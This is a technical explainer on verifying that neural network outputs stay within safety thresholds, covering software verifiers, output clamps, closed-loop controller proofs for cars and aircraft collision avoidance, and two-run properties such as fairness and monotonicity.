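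Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as a whole multiple of a small step. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, because whole numbers add up exactly as long as they don't grow too large for the computer's format. Precision is lower, since the weights and neuron outputs can take fewer values. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied the training and verification of fixed-point networks much less than those of ordinary ones.

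General-purpose software verifiers can check the network's C code directly. The developer states the box as an assumption about the input variables and the thresholds as a condition on the output, such as `l <= y && y <= h`. This condition allows outputs equal to a threshold, as the 2010 definition does. It also rejects NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation, because every such comparison with NaN is false. A search for `y < l || y > h` would miss NaN for the same reason.

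These tools still perform poorly on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 C programs whose correct verdicts were known, with a limit of 15 minutes per program. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. They solved 42% of the problems with a single small layer, but only 3% of the problems in one set of whole networks from the verification competition and 0% in another.

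The tool CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

Counterexamples can also disappear in the translation to C. For 2 of 208 competition problems with an "unsafe" verdict, none of the known counterexamples violated the requirement when the C program ran. Developers should therefore confirm every counterexample on the deployed program.

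The competition networks in the study had between 64 and 512 neurons, which is about the most that software verifiers can handle. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. For networks of this size or larger, a proof over the real numbers with a proven margin is usually more realistic than software verification.

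## What a network that meets the definition can still get wrong

A useless network can meet the 2010 definition, and so can a dangerous one.

### Constant outputs and clamps

The simplest example is a network that ignores its inputs. If all its weights are 0 and its output bias is 6, it recommends 6 milligrams for every patient, so it is safe on any box when the output thresholds are 2 and 10. The definition does not cover accuracy, so developers have to measure it separately. A constant output would do badly on any reasonable set of test examples.

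A clamp is harder to dismiss, because it makes any network safe without making it useless. It clips the output to the thresholds, just as a program can clip inputs to the box. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, build the clamp from two extra ReLU layers, so the result is still an ordinary ReLU network. They were interested in controllers, whose output might be a command to a motor with fixed limits. If y is the original output, the new output is

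l + ReLU(h − l − ReLU(h − y)).

With thresholds of 2 and 10, the first extra layer subtracts the original output from 10, and the second subtracts that result from 8. Each layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, and adding 2 to the second layer's result gives the final output. An original output of 7 becomes 3, then 5, and finally 7 again. An output of 12 becomes 0, then 8, and finally 10. An output of 1 becomes 9, then 0, and finally 2. Outputs already within the thresholds don't change, and the limits hold for every real input, not just those in the box.

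A checker can prove this almost instantly. Whatever y is, the second extra layer produces a value between 0 and h − l, so interval propagation returns [l, h]. The formula given earlier for clipping inputs, here l + ReLU(y − l) − ReLU(y − h), computes the same function, but if the bound on y is [−100, 100], interval propagation gives the wider range [−88, 100].

Checking is therefore useful only when it is done on the network without its clamp. If that network is safe, the clamp never changes the output for any input in the box. If it is unsafe, the counterexample is an input whose output the clamp would change, and the network's true output range shows how large that change can be.

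A large correction by a clamp is a warning that the output may still be wrong. When the correct value lies within the thresholds, clamping brings an out-of-range output closer to it, but often not close enough. With the thresholds its developers wanted, the robot-arm network's prediction of 0.484 metres would become 0.35, which is still 18 centimetres from the hand's real position. Clamping also hides the error, because the clamped value looks normal. A nurse might question a dose of 12 milligrams when the maximum is 10, but has no reason to question a dose of 10.

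It makes sense to use both a proof and a clamp. The proof covers only inputs in the box and usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a clamp can also keep the output within the thresholds l and h when inputs fall outside the box or rounding errors occur. To handle rounding errors, the program should compare the output with l and h directly, because the additions in the ReLU version of the clamp can round the result past a threshold.

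### Allowed values, wrong choice

Suppose a network is meant to keep a car in its lane. The input x is the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and the output is the steering angle in degrees. Positive numbers mean "right" for both. The network −2x steers back towards the centre, and the network 2x steers away from it. On the box [−1, 1], both have the true output range [−2, 2], so they meet the same thresholds, even though 2x drives the car off the road.

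The developer can solve this problem by dividing the box, requiring an output of at most 0 for x from 0 to 1 and at least 0 for x from −1 to 0. The network 2x then fails both checks. Whether the developer divides the box or lets the thresholds vary with the input, somebody has to know which outputs are acceptable in each situation.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues analyse a simple game in which two aircraft fly towards each other. At each step, both choose a vertical acceleration within fixed bounds. One tries to cause a collision, and a small neural network steers the other to avoid it. Most of the time the network's choice hardly matters, but in what the researchers call critical states, only an immediate, suitable acceleration guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

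Researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million small cubes, of which 185,000 were critical, and calculated limits on the acceleration for each critical cube. The network's output provably stayed within these limits in only 21,400 critical cubes, or about 12%. Over 90% of the others contained at least one situation in which the output fell outside the limits. Only 9.9% of randomly simulated encounters ever entered a critical cube, so a tester could run many simulations and see few of these failures.

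### One decision and a whole journey

Threshold safety concerns a single run of the network, but accidents often result from a sequence of outputs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the example of a car catching up with another. A network sets the car's acceleration at least every 0.1 seconds, anywhere from −100 (full braking) to 100 (full acceleration) in the study's units.

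Suppose the gap between the cars is 5 and is closing at a speed of 25. With full braking, the car needs a distance of 25²/(2 × 100) = 3.125 to match the other car's speed, so it can still avoid a crash. If the network outputs 0, the midpoint of the permitted range, for the next 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes inevitable.

Researchers call a property of a single run of the network open-loop. A closed-loop analysis also includes the system that the network controls. The current gap and speed determine the network's output, which determines the next gap and speed through the laws of motion, and the cycle repeats. A typical closed-loop tool starts with a set of possible states. At each step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could have reached, then checks whether that set includes a crash. The sets are usually somewhat too large, for the same reason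 that output bounds are. Each step starts from the previous overestimate, so the sets can grow until they are useless, and the tool covers only a limited time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to a grid before passing them to the ACAS Xu networks, so they could run the networks on every possible input. Starting from the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, they computed which states could have led there one second earlier, given the networks' instructions. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range.

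Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows every instruction at once. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found collisions, including with the original networks and no rounding, although most of these networks provably satisfy property 1. With tighter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, they could prove the rounded system safe. That proof applies to a real aircraft only if its program rounds the inputs in the same way.

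If every state in a region leads in one step to a state in the same region, a system that starts there can never leave, so checking one step is enough for all time. Karg and Lucia used this on a small system with two state variables, both limited to ±5, and a ten-neuron controller whose output had to stay within ±1. A clamp kept the output within its limits but did not guarantee that the state variables would stay within theirs, so they separately proved that one step from anywhere in a chosen region leads back into it.

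The clamped controller stayed within its limits but never brought the system exactly to its target. Karg and Lucia had to adjust the last layer of the original network to fix this. They then proved that the system approaches the target from every starting point in the region.

### Deriving the condition from a proved controller

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, also draws conclusions about unlimited time from single outputs. It starts with a rule for the controller that somebody has already proved safe. In the car example, the rule always permits full braking. It permits a weaker braking rate b only if full braking could still prevent a crash 0.1 seconds later. For a gap p and a closing speed s, the main part of this condition is

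(s − 0.1b)² < 200(p − 0.1s + 0.005b).

With p = 5 and s = 25, b must be more than about 21.6. The original range from −100 to 100 still applies.

Call a state recoverable if full braking can still prevent a crash, which means s² ≤ 200p. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the controller follows the rule, the next state is recoverable, and by induction so is every later state. The researchers prove this in differential dynamic logic, a formal system for reasoning about programs that control physical motion. VerSAILLE then turns the rule into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. If a verification tool proves that the network meets this condition in every recoverable state, the car never crashes, however long the journey.

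Constant thresholds can guarantee that the car stays recoverable from some states. For gaps from 5 to 6 and closing speeds from 20 to 25, the worst case is a gap of 5 and a speed of 25, where any braking rate between 22 and 100 keeps the car recoverable. A threshold check with l = 22 and h = 100 would therefore cover every state in that box. Near the limit of the recoverable states, however, the rule permits almost nothing except full braking, and the boxes would have to be tiny.

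Teuber and colleagues check the curved condition itself. Their tool approximates the curves with straight lines, passes the result to an existing verifier, and then examines each region of counterexamples exactly to remove the spurious ones.

They first applied this to a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe decisions, and simulations confirmed that these decisions could cause crashes. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where the tool had found counterexamples. The tool then took 124 seconds to prove the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

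In a comparison on just 0.009% of the same states, only one of four closed-loop tools proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car would not crash within the next 0.1 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair because VerSAILLE can rely on a rule that people have already proved safe, and the other tools cannot.

In another experiment, a network steered an airship around obstacles in random gusts of wind. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but the tool found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous cases required particular sequences of gusts that almost never occurred in the random tests.

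### Collision-avoidance advice for pilots

The main case study was VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. All nine of its possible instructions are legitimate, so the only possible error is giving one in the wrong situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues had already looked for such errors in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They called an instruction "safeable" if the system could still prevent a collision by changing it one second later, and searched for situations in which the networks gave an instruction that was not safeable when a safeable one existed. Their 42,032 queries took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples, most of them for "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to do anything. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because the researchers made the unsafe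 regions slightly too large so they could describe them with straight lines.

Teuber and colleagues derived an exact condition from an existing proof about collision avoidance. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous instruction, each with six layers of 45 neurons. The table gives their results for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. A counterexample region is a set of inputs that contains at least one violation and on which the network is linear.

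| Previous instruction | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
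| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system instructs the pilot to climb, then changes the instruction to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, although a different instruction would have kept them apart.

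The two "safe" results do not cover "clear of conflict", the instruction for which Julian and colleagues found the most counterexamples. They also assume that the other aircraft stays level. When Teuber and colleagues searched some encounters in which it climbs or descends, they found near collisions for these two networks as well. Like any closed-loop result, the proofs also depend on the model of motion, so the guarantee no longer applies if a pilot responds more slowly than the model assumes.

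### Requirements that compare two runs

Some requirements compare outputs from different runs rather than limit any single output. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network that warns pilots when an aircraft may overrun the runway. It receives the aircraft's weight and speed, the altitude, the temperature, the wind and the slope of the runway, and recommends either landing or going around for another attempt. The verdict must stay the same if only the altitude at which the system makes the calculation changes. Either verdict may be right, so detecting a violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in altitude.

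Output thresholds cannot express requirements such as fairness, stability under small changes and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the output never falls when a certain input rises. For example, a heavier patient should never get a smaller dose. The outputs of the lane-keeping networks 2x and −2x fill the same interval, so both networks meet the same thresholds, even though only 2x is increasing.

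The doubled network from the loan example, with two copies side by side, also works for monotonicity and stability. For monotonicity in one input, the first copy receives x and the second receives x + t, where t is at least 0 and x + t stays within the original interval. The requirement is then

ν(x + t) − ν(x) ≥ 0.

For stability, the second copy receives x + d, where d is between −ε and ε, and the difference between the two outputs must stay between −δ and δ. Both are threshold checks on the doubled network.

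Checking two copies of a network together is much harder than checking one. For a network with 50 ReLU neurons, the second copy raises the maximum number of cases from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Rough bounds also work badly, because they lose the connection between the copies. For example, two copies of a network that outputs its input might receive x and x + d, with x between 0 and 1 and d between −0.01 and 0.01. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but interval propagation treats them as independent and allows a difference of up to 1.01.

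In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) tried the doubled encoding on classifiers with up to 50 neurons. They first had to weaken the requirement that any two sufficiently similar inputs get the same label. Only a network that gives every input the same label can meet that requirement, because any other network has similar inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels. They therefore required equal labels only when the network labels one of the inputs with a confidence above a chosen level. A network with a numerical output doesn't have this problem, since the tolerance δ allows the output to change gradually.

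For a network that rates credit risks, the tool took about 10 seconds to prove that gender does not change the label when the confidence is above 0.5. Another network predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In 26 seconds, the tool found pairs of nearly identical defendants who differed in ethnicity and received different labels, even when it required a confidence above 0.99. At 0.999, it took 171 minutes to prove that there were no such pairs.

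This last proof may not hold for the real network. The tool approximates the confidence, and its guaranteed error bound is at least 0.01, ten times the gap between 0.999 and 1.

### A "boring" property as evidence

In a 2016 post on decomposition.al, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, the computer scientist Lindsey Kuper wrote that keeping an output within a range "seemed a bit boring". Kuper wanted to know whether tools could verify more interesting properties, particularly a classifier's resistance to adversarial examples. The method that prompted the post could check this, but only in a region around one chosen input. Kuper called this a big limitation, and threshold safety does not share it.

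It is also a reasonable part of a larger argument. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set out what a safety case for a neural network should contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They divide it into four goals:

- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
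- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, and they suggest monitoring or bounding the output. If the specified set is an interval, a proof of threshold safety is direct evidence that the network meets their fourth goal. They want this goal to hold even when the inputs are faulty, so either the box has to include faulty readings, or the program has to clip its inputs or clamp its output.

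The other goals need different evidence. A bound on the network's error would support the first. The second matters for the proof, because if the network kept learning in use, the developer would have to repeat the check after every update. The third requires an analysis of how sensors fail.
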